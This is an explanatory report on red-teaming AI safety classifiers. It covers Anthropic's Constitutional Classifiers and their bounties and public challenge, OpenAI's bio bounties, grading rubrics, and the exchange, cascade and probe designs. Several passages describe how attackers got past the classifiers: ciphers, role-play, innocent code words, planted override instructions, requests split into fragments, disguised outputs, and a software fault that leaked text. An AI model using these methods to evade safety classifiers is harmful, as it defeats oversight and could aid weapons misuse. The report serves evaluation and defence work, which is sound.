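# Adversarial testing of AI safety classifiers at large laboratories and in openly released guard models

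## Safety classifiers, jailbreaks and how resistance is measured

A safety classifier is a model that reads what goes into or comes out of an AI system and flags or blocks harmful content. Companies that run large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as Claude and ChatGPT, train those models to refuse dangerous requests, but people keep finding wordings that get round the training. The classifier is a second defence, a separate model that only decides whether text may pass. Some of the largest developers build their own classifiers and pay people to attack them. Smaller companies mostly download a ready-made classifier, called an open guard model, and run it alongside their product. Both kinds need testing to establish how well they resist attack, and the results are easy to misread.

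### Where a classifier sits

An input classifier reads the user's request before the main model answers it. An output classifier reads the answer, and can do so while the main model is still writing. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) describes a pair built for Anthropic's assistant, Claude. After each token (a word or piece of a word), the output classifier estimates p(harmful | t₁, …, tₖ), the probability that the complete answer will be harmful given the k tokens written so far. If this score passes a set limit, the system cuts the answer off. The user keeps the text that arrived before the cut, so a classifier that reacts late lets harmful text through.

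Checking requests and answers separately can miss attacks in which the request sets up a code with the model, because the coded answer looks harmless on its own. Sharma and colleagues trained their input classifier to catch such requests. Anthropic later replaced the separate input and output classifiers with an "exchange" classifier, which checks the answer together with the request. The redesign also added a first stage that needs little computing power. In this stage, a probe, which is a small classifier that works from the main model's internal computations, screens every exchange and passes suspicious ones to a stronger classifier. A false alarm at the first stage therefore uses some extra computing time, whereas in the older design it would have denied the user an answer.

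### Thresholds and refusal rates

The system blocks any text that the classifier scores above a chosen threshold. Lowering the threshold misses fewer attacks but blocks more innocent users, and raising it does the reverse. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) uses the term "operating point" for the two numbers that a given threshold produces: the true-positive rate (the share of harmful texts the classifier flags) and the false-positive rate (the share of harmless texts it flags). Neither rate is much use alone, because a defence that blocked everything would look excellent on a test made only of harmful prompts. *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026) makes this point about block rates.

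In practice, most of the conversations a classifier blocks are false positives, because dangerous requests are rare. Suppose a service handles a million conversations a day, twenty of them real attempts to get help with a weapon. A classifier with a false-positive rate of half a percent would block about 5,000 harmless conversations and at most twenty harmful ones. On ordinary traffic, the refusal rate, which is the share of traffic a safeguard blocks, therefore reflects almost entirely mistaken blocks.

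For one of their systems, Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations of input and output thresholds and kept the one that caught the most jailbreak attempts within fixed limits on false positives. They allowed the false-positive rate to exceed that of the same system without classifiers by at most half a percentage point on multi-turn conversations from WildChat, a public collection of real chatbot logs, and by at most five points on OR-Bench, a benchmark of harmless prompts that models tend to refuse.

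A classifier's refusal rate also depends on the traffic used to measure it. *Safety Monitors Mostly Catch What the Model Already Refuses* (2026) set each monitor's threshold to flag 1% of one public pool of ordinary chats, and the same thresholds flagged 2.0 to 3.6% of a second pool. Harmless prompts that contain alarming words, such as a programmer's question about killing a process, are known to cause wrong blocks, and *Efficient Safety Guardrails through Latent Dual-Hypothesis Reasoning with On-Demand Trace Reconstruction* (2026) tests for them separately. A company whose customers ask about chemistry or computer security will probably see more wrong blocks than the classifier's maker reports. Adjusting the threshold may not help. *When Are Reasoning-Based Guardrails Not Efficient?* (2026) describes a guard whose scores are nearly all at zero or one, so there is no useful range in which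 to move the threshold.

### Jailbreaks and universal jailbreaks

A jailbreak is an input that gets a system to give help its safeguards should refuse. Many jailbreaks work for one question but fail on the next. A universal jailbreak is a single attack strategy that works on most harmful requests in a domain, such as chemical weapons. Sharma and colleagues also require the answers to be highly detailed and specific. Such an attack in effect removes the model's safeguards.

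Developers who worry about weapons care most about universal jailbreaks because they expect the attacker to be a non-expert. Unlike a specialist who lacks one fact and can judge whether the answer is right, a non-expert needs help with many steps in a row and cannot check any of it. Sharma and colleagues argue that such a person gains much only if the answers are reliable, detailed and cover nearly every question. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes this attacker as someone with little or no experience in the field and less than $30,000 to spend, who puts more than two weeks into the attempt.

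Sharma and colleagues model a scientific process as a chain of steps that must all succeed. They assume that a step succeeds 95% of the time when the answer is as detailed as an unguarded model's, 50% of the time with half the detail, and 5% of the time with less. With full detail throughout, a twenty-step process succeeds with probability 0.95²⁰, or about 36%. If the attacker gets full detail on ten steps and half the detail on the other ten, the probability falls to 0.95¹⁰ × 0.5¹⁰, or about 0.06%, so in this model a classifier that lets some detail through still stops nearly all novices.

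The model is crude, as Sharma and colleagues acknowledge. Real steps depend on one another and differ in difficulty, and a novice who gets stuck can ask a follow-up question. Chatbots are designed to answer such questions, so a vague answer probably hinders the novice much less than the calculation implies. The argument also fits weapons better than other harms. When the harm is one abusive message or one piece of bad advice to someone in crisis, one failure of the safeguard is enough to cause it.

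Studies differ on how many harmful requests an attack must succeed on to count as universal. Clymer and colleagues require a procedure that turns any question into an input that gets the same answer as unrestricted access would. *AI Security Leaderboard* (Timm, Struppek and colleagues, 2026), a report from the research organisation FAR.AI, counts an attack as universal when it succeeds on more than 75% of the test requests in at least one domain. Anthropic's first bounty, which paid outsiders to break its classifiers, sought attacks that got answers to all ten of its questions. By count alone, an attack that got answers to eight of ten questions would meet FAR.AI's standard but not Anthropic's.

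### How graders decide that an attack worked

A model may answer a forbidden question with a refusal, a complete set of instructions, or nonsense that looks like instructions. Graders therefore need a reference answer, usually from a helpful-only model (one without safety training), which shows how detailed an unguarded answer would be.

Sharma and colleagues first have the helpful-only model answer the target question several times. A language model then picks out the key technical points in those answers, sorts them by topic and merges them into a rubric, or checklist, for that question. When an attacker submits an output from the guarded system, another language model counts how many of the rubric's topics it covers. If the output is in code, a model first translates it into plain English. The researchers then compare the count with the helpful-only model's average, because even an unguarded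 answer typically covers only about two-thirds of the rubric.

An attack success rate, the share of attempts that obtain the harmful content, depends on the grader's threshold, which can vary even within a single paper. For their bounty, Sharma and colleagues required an output to reach half the helpful-only model's average score. For their automated tests, they required a quarter of that score and a check that the output answered the question. If the helpful-only model covered eight of a rubric's twelve topics on average, an output covering three would fall short of the four required for the bounty but could pass the automated tests, which would require two.

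Rubrics count topics, and Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that theirs had difficulty telling general knowledge from usable instructions. Timm and colleagues try to limit this problem by adding two more automatic graders, one for how fully the output complies and one for whether it addresses the attacker's goal. An attack counts as successful only if it passes all three. They compared the graders with human labels on 600 responses and found that the graders counted 2.3% of failed attacks as successes and missed 23.6% of real successes, so they probably undercount successful attacks. The human labellers specialised in attacking models, not in biology or chemistry, so their labels cannot establish whether any of the answers would have worked in a laboratory.

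*The Missing Compliance Class* (2026) says a reported success rate depends jointly on the harmful requests, the attack wording wrapped around them, the model's settings, the grader and the rubric. Anyone who compares rates across two papers is therefore comparing all of these at once. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) separates two of these choices, with one document for how to score a response and another for which scores count as a violation, so the benchmark's makers can revise each separately.

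### Static tests and adaptive attacks

Red teaming means attacking a system, with permission, to find its weaknesses. The attackers may be employees, contractors or members of the public in a bug bounty, a programme that pays outsiders for the weaknesses they report. In automated red teaming, software generates the attacks, often using another language model. In both cases, the results depend heavily on whether the attacker can learn from earlier attempts.

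A static test uses a fixed set of prompts. In an adaptive attack, the attacker revises the attack based on the system's responses. Timm and colleagues make the same distinction, and they count as static both a program that rewrites a prompt once without seeing any response and a follow-up message written in advance. *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security* (2018), a paper on image classifiers, uses an older definition that emphasises knowledge of the design. Under that definition, the attacker starts work after the defender has fully specified the defence, and exploits what is known about it.

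Suppose a guard catches 950 of the 1,000 prompts in a published test set, a 95% detection rate. An attacker with one request can keep rewording it until a phrasing passes. If each rewording had an independent 5% chance of passing, fourteen tries would give slightly better than even odds of success, and forty-five would give about 90%. Real tries are not independent, because a guard may catch every rewording of one kind and miss every rewording of another. An attacker who notices which kind gets through will therefore do better than one who varies the wording at random. If the phrasing that passes also works for the attacker's next question, the attacker is on the way to a universal jailbreak.

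*The Attacker Moves Second* (2025) warns that a robust defence appears "deceptively easy" to build when it is tested against fixed attackers. Published attack sets have a further problem. Developers patch the exact prompts that circulate widely, so a high score may show only that the developer has seen the test. Timm and colleagues mention this as their reason for adapting public attacks before using them. Static tests are still useful because they take few resources to run, can be repeated, and give cause for concern when a system scores badly, regardless of its other results. *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025), which covers attacks hidden in material that Google's Gemini models read, treats non-adaptive tests as a baseline that misses what a well-resourced attacker would do next.

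### What to ask of a robustness claim

A successful attack proves a weakness, whoever carried it out. Most claims of robustness, however, rest on failed attacks, which prove very little unless we know how hard the attackers tried. Six facts matter most in weighing these claims.

- Who attacked. Clymer and colleagues recommend contractors hired for their skill at evading safeguards, alongside participants in an open competition. None of the contractors should hold shares in the developer, since shareholders gain when the system ships. The attackers should also know at least as much about the safeguards as a real attacker would.

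- For how long. Finding nothing in ten hours and finding nothing in a thousand are different results. Clymer and colleagues would plot, for each attacker, the number of harmful requests fulfilled against the time spent, which tells a reader more than a total does.

- With what feedback. An organiser can penalise wrong submissions, score every submission for free, or hand the attackers the correct answers in advance. Each of these makes the attack easier than the one before, so survival counts for more. A novice outside the exercise has no grader to consult.

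- For what reward. A flat wage gives little reason to persist. A prize that pays out at half the unguarded detail gives no reason to go on to full detail.

- Against which version. Developers retrain classifiers and move thresholds, and an update to the main model can shift the operating point of a probe that nobody touched. The UK AI Security Institute's *Principles for safeguard evaluation* advise developers to reassess their safeguards regularly, because new jailbreaks appear after deployment.

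- At what refusal rate. A prototype too strict for any paying customer can resist a great deal.

The instructions given to red-teamers also matter. Feffer, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, reviewed 228 red-teaming exercises and methods and found that the instructions differed in thirteen ways, including the expertise required, the time limits and the incentives. They call results published without the instructions uninterpretable, which is about right for unsuccessful attacks but too strong for successful ones.

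### Small developers and open guard models

A small developer here is a team that deploys AI products behind a guard it did not train and has no staff for attack research. An open guard model, such as Meta's Llama Guard, is a safety classifier whose weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) anyone can download. The developer runs the guard on its own or rented servers, sends every user message and answer through it, and blocks or logs whatever it flags. The developer can keep the default settings or, if the guard gives usable scores, tune a threshold on its own traffic.

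Open weights let a developer inspect and test a guard model before relying on it, but they also let an attacker download the same model and try phrasings in private, without risking an account ban or leaving logs for anyone to read. *Self-Evolving Defense* (2026) describes the imbalance that results when a defence stays fixed while attackers keep learning about it. A large laboratory can reduce that imbalance by monitoring its traffic and retraining. A small developer usually has to wait for the maker's next release, and depends on what the maker or an outside tester chose to publish for the six facts above.

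## Bounties paid to human attackers

Anthropic has published most of those six facts for its first bounty. Sharma and colleagues ran the programme through HackerOne, which manages bug bounties for other firms. The target was a prototype that guarded Claude 3.5 Sonnet with an input classifier and an output classifier. Anthropic had built both classifiers from the same model and trained them to block help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

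### Anthropic's first bounty

About 800 people applied, mostly through an announcement on Anthropic's website. The form asked about their jailbreaking experience and included open-ended questions. Another Anthropic model, Claude 3 Opus, scored the answers for effort, skill and ethics. Anthropic invited 405 people, including academics, contractors with experience of attacking language models, full-time bug hunters and some newcomers. Of these, 183 became active, which Sharma and colleagues define as sending at least 15 queries and triggering the classifiers at least three times.

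Anthropic gave all participants the same ten weapons questions, which it had judged safe to share. A report could earn up to $15,000, depending on how many questions it answered. An answer counted if it scored at least half of a helpful-only model's average score. Participants knew how the system was built. For most of the programme, they also learned which of their answers had passed and could resubmit once. Anthropic paid $95,000 in total.

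The hours worked are an estimate, because nobody timed the participants. The researchers divided the system's logs into periods of equal length, counted a person as working in any period that contained at least one of their queries, and added up the periods. To choose the length of a period, they asked 69 participants how long they had worked and took the length that best matched the replies. This gave an estimate of 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The "over 3,000 hours" in Anthropic's headline claim is the bottom of that interval. Sharma and colleagues acknowledge that the whole interval is too high if participants exaggerated their hours.

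The estimate averages about 26 hours per active participant, or a little over three working days. The attacker in Clymer and colleagues' safety case spends more than two weeks. Some participants surely worked far longer than the average, but even with a total in the thousands of hours, few or none may have made an attempt as long as the one the developer fears.

The participants submitted 113 reports. None answered all ten questions, even at half the detail of an unguarded model's answers. The researchers excluded 28 reports as invalid, off-topic or replaced by a resubmission, and analysed the other 85. Nine of these answered more than six questions at half detail. When the researchers required the full detail of a helpful-only model's answer, no report answered more than five questions, and the best participant answered six across all their submissions.

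The questions also differed greatly in difficulty. Only four reports answered the hardest one at half detail, while more than thirty answered the easiest. If all ten questions had been like the easiest, the system would have appeared much weaker. Sharma and colleagues recommend choosing questions that a real attacker would need answered, which is sensible but requires someone who knows how such weapons are made.

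The prototype achieved these results while refusing about 44% of the ordinary traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's public chat service, because the researchers had put robustness first. The bounty therefore shows that determined people can fail to break a very strict classifier, but not whether they would also fail against one that refuses few enough legitimate requests for customers to accept.

### Grading tricks and a deployment fault

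Most of the best reports owed their scores to weaknesses in the grading. Some participants replaced the dangerous terms in a question with vaguer or more innocent ones. Others got the model to write very long answers that touched on more of the rubric's topics. Because the rubric counts topics, both methods can raise a score without producing usable instructions. Sharma and colleagues reproduce two submissions that answered a question about a toxin with general accounts of laboratory extraction. One covered five of the rubric's twelve topics and the other eight, compared with ten for an unguarded answer. After reading such outputs, the researchers concluded that many high-scoring ones were much less useful than their scores implied, and that participants had mostly exploited the grading rather than defeated the classifiers.

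That is probably right about the scores, but it also weakens the main result. The 4,720 hours include time participants spent pleasing the grader, so they overstate the effort that went into getting real instructions past the classifiers. Rewording may also help a real attacker, since someone with some training might be able to ask about a harmless substance and apply the answer to a dangerous one. A novice probably could not, and the classifiers exist mainly to stop novices, but there is no sharp line between novices and people with some training.

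Participants tried some well-known universal jailbreaks, which work on models without classifiers even when the request is openly harmful, but no successful report used one. This is better evidence that the classifiers work than the scores are, since it does not depend on the rubric.

One report at first appeared to contain a universal jailbreak. Anthropic found that the output classifier had correctly flagged the harmful answers, but an error in the surrounding software let up to 128 more tokens reach the user after the flag. That is roughly a hundred words, enough for a good deal of technical detail. Sharma and colleagues attribute the error to the deployment and do not count it against the classifiers. This is fair for a study of classifiers, though an attacker would still have received the information.

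The fault matters beyond Anthropic because no test of a classifier on its own could have found it. A company that downloads a guard model has to write the software that connects the guard to its product, and can make the same kind of mistake even if the guard works perfectly. An answer can also be cut off too late without any fault. In a separate automated check on improved classifiers, the researchers cut each blocked answer where the output classifier would have stopped it and examined the text the user would already have seen. That text was harmful in 1.17% of about 10,000 attack attempts.

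### The same attacks with and without classifiers

To find out how much each part of the system contributed, the researchers reran a random 10% of the bounty prompts on different versions of the system. They counted an attempt as successful if the answer had at least half the detail of the helpful-only model's answer. The prompts succeeded about 16% of the time on the helpful-only model, 14% on the model with ordinary safety training, 2% with the input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers.

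The 16% is surprisingly low, since it means that about five in six of these prompts would have failed even against a model with no safeguards. Sharma and colleagues suggest that participants had changed the questions so much to get past the classifiers that the answers no longer matched the rubric. To avoid a classifier, an attacker must move away from the question they want answered. The small gap between 16% and 14% suggests that the model's own training to refuse did little against these attackers, and that the classifiers supplied most of the protection.

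The 2% is hard to interpret, however, because the test was static. The participants wrote their prompts against a system with two classifiers. Had they faced the input classifier alone, they would have adapted to it and probably succeeded more than 2% of the time. A small developer who runs a guard only on incoming messages therefore cannot count on a success rate this low.

The same caution applies to a later version of the classifiers, which did better than the prototype on these prompts. The later version is also far more practical, refusing only about 1.74% of Claude.ai traffic compared with the prototype's 44%. But the participants had never attacked it, as Sharma and colleagues point out, so its apparent advantage was measured on attacks aimed at the prototype.

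### From ten questions to a whole process

Sharma and colleagues also use the bounty results to set the numbers in the multi-step model, in which a scientific process succeeds only if every step does. Their best participant got full detail on six questions out of ten, so they assume that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting full detail at each step and a 40% chance of getting half the detail.

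If the attacker needs full detail at each of ten independent steps, the chance of getting it every time is 0.6¹⁰, or about 0.6%. The model in the paper is kinder to the attacker, because a half-detailed answer still gives a 50% chance of completing the step, against 95% for a detailed one. The chance of completing a single step is then

0.6 × 0.95 + 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.77,

and the chance of completing ten is 0.77¹⁰, or about 7%. With an unguarded model it would be 0.95¹⁰, or about 60%. So for a ten-step process the classifiers reduce the attacker's chances by a factor of about eight, which is useful but would not reassure anyone who feared a large number of attackers.

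The very large reductions appear only in longer processes. Over fifty steps, the unguarded attacker succeeds about 7.7% of the time and the guarded one about twice in a million attempts, a roughly 36,000-fold reduction. Sharma and colleagues, who sampled outcomes from the model, report a median reduction of 100,000-fold. They present the result as an illustration and think the 60% figure is generous to the attacker, because participants had feedback, the grading inflated their scores, and the figure is for the best of more than a hundred people.

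All these calculations multiply the same probability by itself, which is valid only if success at one step is independent of success at the next. A universal jailbreak violates that assumption because it works on every question. Suppose that 60 of 100 attackers have one and the other 40 have nothing. Any single question still gets a detailed answer 60% of the time, but 60% of the attackers now get full detail on all ten steps, compared with 0.6% under independence. The average success rate per question is the same in both cases. Distinguishing them requires checking whether any single attacker got detailed answers to every question, and nobody did in the first bounty.

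Differences in difficulty have the opposite effect. If five steps have a 90% chance each and five have a 30% chance, the average is still 60%, but all ten succeed only 0.14% of the time. Which steps are hard then matters a great deal. A classifier may be enough by itself if it reliably protects one step that no attacker can skip, but even strong protection for a step described in any textbook helps very little.

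The model also assumes that each attacker has to find a jailbreak alone. In practice, one person can discover a jailbreak and another can use it. If a skilled hobbyist posts a working method online, every reader has the same high chance of success at every step until the developer notices the method and blocks it. This is the main reason a single universal jailbreak matters more than many partial successes.

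### The public challenge of February 2025

In Anthropic's second test, from 3 to 10 February 2025, anyone could try to jailbreak a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet protected by classifiers that covered chemical weapons. The test had eight levels with one question each, and an automatic grader decided whether the model's answer was detailed enough to pass. Anthropic offered no money at first, but on 5 February it announced $10,000 for the first person to pass all eight levels and $20,000 for the first to do so with a universal jailbreak.

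Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days of Anthropic's contest. Four participants, one of them a team of two, did so on the sixth and seventh days. Sharma and colleagues judged that one of the four had used a universal jailbreak. They considered a second participant's jailbreak borderline because it required feeding in parts of the answer to the last question and substantially reworking the attack for some of the other questions. The remaining two got detailed answers to every question, but their methods did not meet the contest's definition of universal. Anthropic paid prizes to all four, totaling $55,000.

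The figure of 3,700 hours comes from this challenge and is easy to confuse with the "over 3,000 hours" of the first bounty. It covers 339 people, who held more than 300,000 chats with the system. Sharma and colleagues counted only those who passed at least one question, to leave out people with no real experience of jailbreaking. Altogether, 13,960 users tried the system, in more than 800,000 chats and for more than 10,000 hours. About 2.4% of them got past the first level, and four entries got past the last.

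The most successful strategies were codes and ciphers that hid the answer from the output classifier, role-play, innocent words in place of dangerous ones, and instructions planted in the text to override the system's own. The classifiers' designers had anticipated most of these, but ciphers worked even though the input classifier had been trained against coded requests. Innocent words also worked, although in the first bounty the researchers had treated similar rewording mainly as a way of fooling the grader.

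The grader made mistakes here too, though they seem to have mattered little. It refused to grade about 1% of submissions overall and about 10% on the fourth question, apparently because it was a model trained to avoid harmful material. Sharma and colleagues estimate that 0.26% of all submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run. They also regraded the submissions of the two users who stopped one level short of the end.

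Anthropic gives two reasons why the challenge was easier than a real attack. Participants could check an answer with the grader in moments, while a real attacker could check it only by following its instructions. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, whereas in normal service it could investigate users who repeatedly trigger them and retrain the classifiers. The first reason is convincing, but the second, though true of Anthropic, doesn't apply to most companies that rely on a downloaded guard.

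The challenge also allows a comparison between human and automated testing. In the same announcement, Sharma and colleagues report that updated classifiers let 4.4% of 10,000 machine-generated attacks succeed, against 86% without classifiers, and raised refusals on Claude.ai traffic by only 0.38 percentage points. In the paper they add that no single prompt transformation had drawn answers to all ten test questions. People who could see what failed and try again then found, within a week, a strategy that drew answers to all eight questions in the challenge. Anthropic gave no separate refusal rate for the classifiers used in the challenge, so it is difficult to say how practical that system was.

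### OpenAI's biology bounties

OpenAI pays for the same kind of discovery but keeps the outcome private. In 2025, it invited researchers to attack ChatGPT agent, a version of ChatGPT that carries out tasks for the user. It offered $25,000 for a single prompt that got the agent to answer ten biological and chemical questions, and $10,000 to the first team that got all ten answered using several prompts. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 bio bug bounty* (2025) repeated these terms a few weeks later.

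The bounty for GPT-5.5, which opened in April 2026, had a shorter list of five questions. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 Bio Bounty Program* (2026) offered $25,000 to the first person to get answers to all five with one prompt. The prompt had to work from a new chat without triggering OpenAI's moderation, and the programme covered the model only in Codex Desktop, a coding application. In July, OpenAI (2026) turned this into a standing programme and doubled the top reward to $50,000, for both GPT-5.5 and its successor, GPT-5.6. Testing of GPT-5.5 ended on 27 July, leaving only GPT-5.6 in scope.

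Even if OpenAI reported that nobody had won, these rules would limit what that result could prove. Anthropic's first bounty paid for each report according to the number of questions answered. OpenAI pays its large prize only for the first complete success and gives smaller awards at its discretion, so a researcher who has answered three questions out of five has less reason to continue. Requiring a single prompt in a new chat also seems to exclude attacks that build up over a conversation, which were among the methods Anthropic's participants used. Safeguards can also behave differently in a coding application than in an ordinary chat window.

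OpenAI vets applicants, and everyone it accepts signs a non-disclosure agreement. In OpenAI's April 2026 terms, the agreement covers "all prompts, completions, findings, and communications". OpenAI's announcements include no results for any of these programmes, such as how many people took part, how long they worked, how many questions they answered or whether anyone won the main prize.

Some of this secrecy is justified, because a universal jailbreak for biology is dangerous for as long as it works and the answers it produces could be dangerous for much longer. Outsiders don't need to see either. But the number of participants, the estimated hours and the highest number of questions answered would give an attacker almost nothing. Anthropic published all three for its first bounty, along with the classes of methods that succeeded. An agreement that covers "findings" restricts more than the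 jailbreaks and answers, because it can prevent a participant from even saying that the safeguards failed.

Without results, even the rise from $25,000 to $50,000 is ambiguous. OpenAI may have raised the reward to attract more effort after nobody had won, to find the next weakness quickly after somebody had, or because good researchers would not work for $25,000. The announcement is consistent with all three explanations, which imply quite different things about the safeguards.

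In another case, OpenAI safely released some results without revealing any attack. According to OpenAI, the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, tested the safeguards of ChatGPT agent and GPT-5 between May and August 2025. The institute attacked a prototype, OpenAI strengthened it, and the institute attacked again, with meetings about once a week. With this close access, the institute's skilled testers found weaknesses before release and produced more than a dozen detailed vulnerability reports, some of which led to changes in the product.

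Researchers outside the private programme have few other ways to be paid for a jailbreak. In March 2026, OpenAI (2026) opened a public bounty for safety and abuse problems in its products, but it excludes jailbreaks and directs researchers to the private campaigns. Help Net Security's *OpenAI raises top bug bounty payout to $172,000 with bonuses* (2026) reports that the increases OpenAI announced in November 2026 apply to a separate programme for software vulnerabilities. An exceptional critical report can now earn up to $172,000 in that programme, but the basic reward for most critical software flaws stops at $30,000, compared with $50,000 for a universal biology jailbreak.

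### How much a bounty without a winner proves

The results of Anthropic's two programmes do not establish that the prototype in the first bounty was harder to break than the system in the February challenge. In that challenge, 339 serious participants produced one universal jailbreak. If the prototype had been equally easy to break, 183 similar people would still have found none about 58% of the time. Measured by hours instead, the rate was one universal jailbreak per 3,700 hours, and at that rate 4,720 hours would have produced none about 28% of the time. These estimates are rough because they rest on a single success and the two programmes differed in their questions, feedback and participants. Still, the prototype may well have had a universal jailbreak that slightly more effort would have found.

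Even if every participant in a bounty fails, someone who didn't take part might still succeed against the real product. Anthropic had to screen applicants partly for ethics, so the people it most needed to worry about were the least likely to take part. Someone who already had a working method might also have kept it secret, either to go on using it or because it was worth more elsewhere. More hours of work by the participants would not close these gaps.

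A prize can also be too small to attract the strongest attackers, which is a separate problem from paying out at half detail, a limitation that Sharma and colleagues list in their study. A reward of $15,000 or $50,000 is substantial for a student but modest for a team of specialists who could spend months on the problem. If nobody claims it, the most we can conclude is that no participant found an attack they considered worth reporting for that amount.

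Bounties are better at finding faults than at showing that none remain. A single participant exposed the 128-token error that Anthropic's own checks had missed, and the February winners showed which kinds of attack the next classifiers would have to stop. Those findings remain useful after the product changes, because a developer can test each new version for the same weakness. A failure to break the system becomes outdated much sooner. OpenAI stopped testing GPT-5.5 about three months after it first invited applications, and Anthropic's participants never attacked the more practical classifiers that followed the prototype. Anthropic later partly addressed this problem by paying people to attack several successive versions of its classifiers.

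## Repeated testing of four versions of Anthropic's classifiers

Anthropic's later campaigns tested systems far more practical than the strict prototype in its first bounty. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) describes four of these systems, each of which refused less than 0.1% of real traffic. The researchers redesigned the classifiers between campaigns, partly to stop attacks that had worked and partly to cut costs.

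Participants had to get a guarded Claude model to answer eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. As in the first bounty, an answer counted if it scored at least half as well as an unguarded model's. Cunningham and colleagues call an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it got the model to answer more than five of the eight questions that well. They compare the systems by high-risk vulnerabilities per thousand queries, because participants attacked some systems far more than others.

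### Attacks on separate input and output classifiers

The oldest of the four systems had the same design as the prototype from the first bounty. Participants found 13 high-risk vulnerabilities in it. Four of these worked on all eight questions, and the participants who found them reported spending 27 hours on average.

Anthropic had cautioned in its *AI Safety Level 3 Deployment Safeguards Report* (2025) that its earlier red-teaming results might not carry over to its products, because the deployed classifiers were smaller and had to raise fewer false alarms.

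Cunningham and colleagues describe two classes of attack that got past the old design. In a reconstruction attack, the attacker splits a harmful request into pieces and spreads them through a longer, innocent text. No single piece looks harmful to the input classifier, but the model can reassemble the request and answer it. In an output obfuscation attack, the attacker has the model disguise its answer so that it looks innocent to the output classifier, for example by using harmless names for dangerous substances. An attacker can combine the two to get past both classifiers.

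Cunningham and colleagues point out that many common encodings used to disguise answers can be decoded without the request, so a better output classifier could catch them. But no classifier that reads only the answer can decode a private code, however accurate the classifier is.

Anthropic's *Strengthening our safeguards through collaboration with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that testers from two government bodies, the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation and the UK AI Security Institute, also found these weaknesses. Some of their universal jailbreaks broke harmful text into harmless-looking parts. The testers also found that false notes added to a text could stop the classifiers from detecting anything, a fault that Anthropic has since fixed. Another universal jailbreak encoded the whole exchange, and Anthropic responded by restructuring its safeguards instead of just blocking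 that attack. Anthropic doesn't name the new structure, but it was probably the exchange classifier.

The government testers had much more help than bounty participants did. Anthropic gave them versions of its models with and without safeguards, details of the architecture, a list of known vulnerabilities and the classifiers' scores during testing. At critical times, the two sides were in contact every day.

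### Reading the answer together with the request

An exchange classifier first reads the request on its own, as an input classifier does. It then reads the answer in small batches as the main model writes it, with the request still in view. This lets it recognise a private code set up in the request. It can also catch reconstruction attacks it missed in the request, because the answer often puts the pieces together in a form that resembles the ciphers it was trained to block. Cunningham and colleagues needed no special training method for this. They took their input classifier, a fine-tuned version of the small model Claude Haiku 3.5, and had it read the answers too.

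Participants found two high-risk vulnerabilities in this system in 226,000 queries, about half the rate for the old design. One of them worked on all eight questions and took one participant 100 hours to find.

However, the new system also checked answers with Haiku, a larger model than the old system used, which is why it cost about 50% more to run. Some of the improvement may therefore have come from the larger model and not from showing it the request. A cleaner experiment would have given the old design an equally large output classifier. The evidence on universal jailbreaks is weaker still, because the rates are close (four in 695,000 queries, or 5.8 per million, and one in 226,000, or 4.4 per million) and the lower one is based on a single attack.

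### Saving money with a cascade

Cunningham and colleagues next tried to reduce the compute required by using a two-stage system, or cascade. In the first version, a separate small model screened every exchange. A later version used a probe for this step.

Suppose the accurate classifier costs one unit per exchange. The cheap one costs about a third of a unit and passes on about 10% of exchanges, so the average cost is

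1/3 + 0.1 × 1 ≈ 0.43,

less than half the cost of using the accurate classifier on everything. The first stage accounts for about 77% of the total, so any further saving had to come mainly from there. Compared with the single exchange classifier, the whole system cost 5.4 times less. Much of that came from other improvements, since the newer second-stage classifier was already three times cheaper by itself.

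In a cascade, an attack missed by the first classifier, which uses less compute, never reaches the more accurate one. To reduce this risk, the researchers set the first-stage threshold low enough to flag the vast majority of the attacks in their internal collection. According to Cunningham and colleagues, OpenAI also uses two stages, but its first stage checks only whether a text is about biology. This is simpler than recognising an attempted jailbreak, but the check may fail if the attacker disguises the subject.

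Bounty participants found five high-risk vulnerabilities in 569,000 queries, almost exactly the rate for the single exchange classifier, and no universal jailbreak. But Cunningham and colleagues disclose in a footnote that expert attackers outside the bounty did find universal jailbreaks for the cascade, with substantial effort and automated tools.

### Adding a probe on the guarded model

The production system, the last of the four, replaces the cheap classifier with a linear probe. As a language model works, it represents each token at each layer by a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe multiplies each of these numbers by a learned weight and adds up the results:

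zₜ = W · ψₜ + b

Here ψₜ is the list of activations at token t, W is the list of weights and b is a constant. The result is a score z, called a logit, which the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ) converts into a probability. A logit of 0 means a 50% chance that the exchange is harmful, and higher logits mean a higher chance.

The probe needs almost no extra computation because it reads activations the main model has already computed. In an example from Cunningham and colleagues, a probe that reads every layer of Gemma 3 27B, an open model from Google, needs about 377,000 arithmetic operations per token. A separate classifier built on the smaller Gemma 3 4B would need about 8 billion, roughly 20,000 times as many.

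Training a probe to work while the answer is still being written is harder, because each training example has only one label for the whole exchange. Suppose two exchanges begin with the same harmless paragraph, and only one goes on to something dangerous. Ordinary training would push the probe towards a score of 50% throughout the shared paragraph, although nothing in it is harmful. Cunningham and colleagues avoid this by giving each token's error the weight

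wₜ = exp(z̄ₜ/τ) / Σₛ exp(z̄ₛ/τ),

where z̄ₜ is the average logit over the last 16 tokens and τ, which they set to 1, controls how unequal the weights are. A token with an average logit of 4 then counts about 400 times as much as one with −2. The harmless paragraph hardly counts, so the probe can score it as harmless without penalty. In an exchange that is harmless throughout, most of the weight falls on the probe's worst false alarm. That is appropriate, since one false alarm is enough to cut off a real answer. Averaging over 16 tokens prevents one odd token from causing an alarm.

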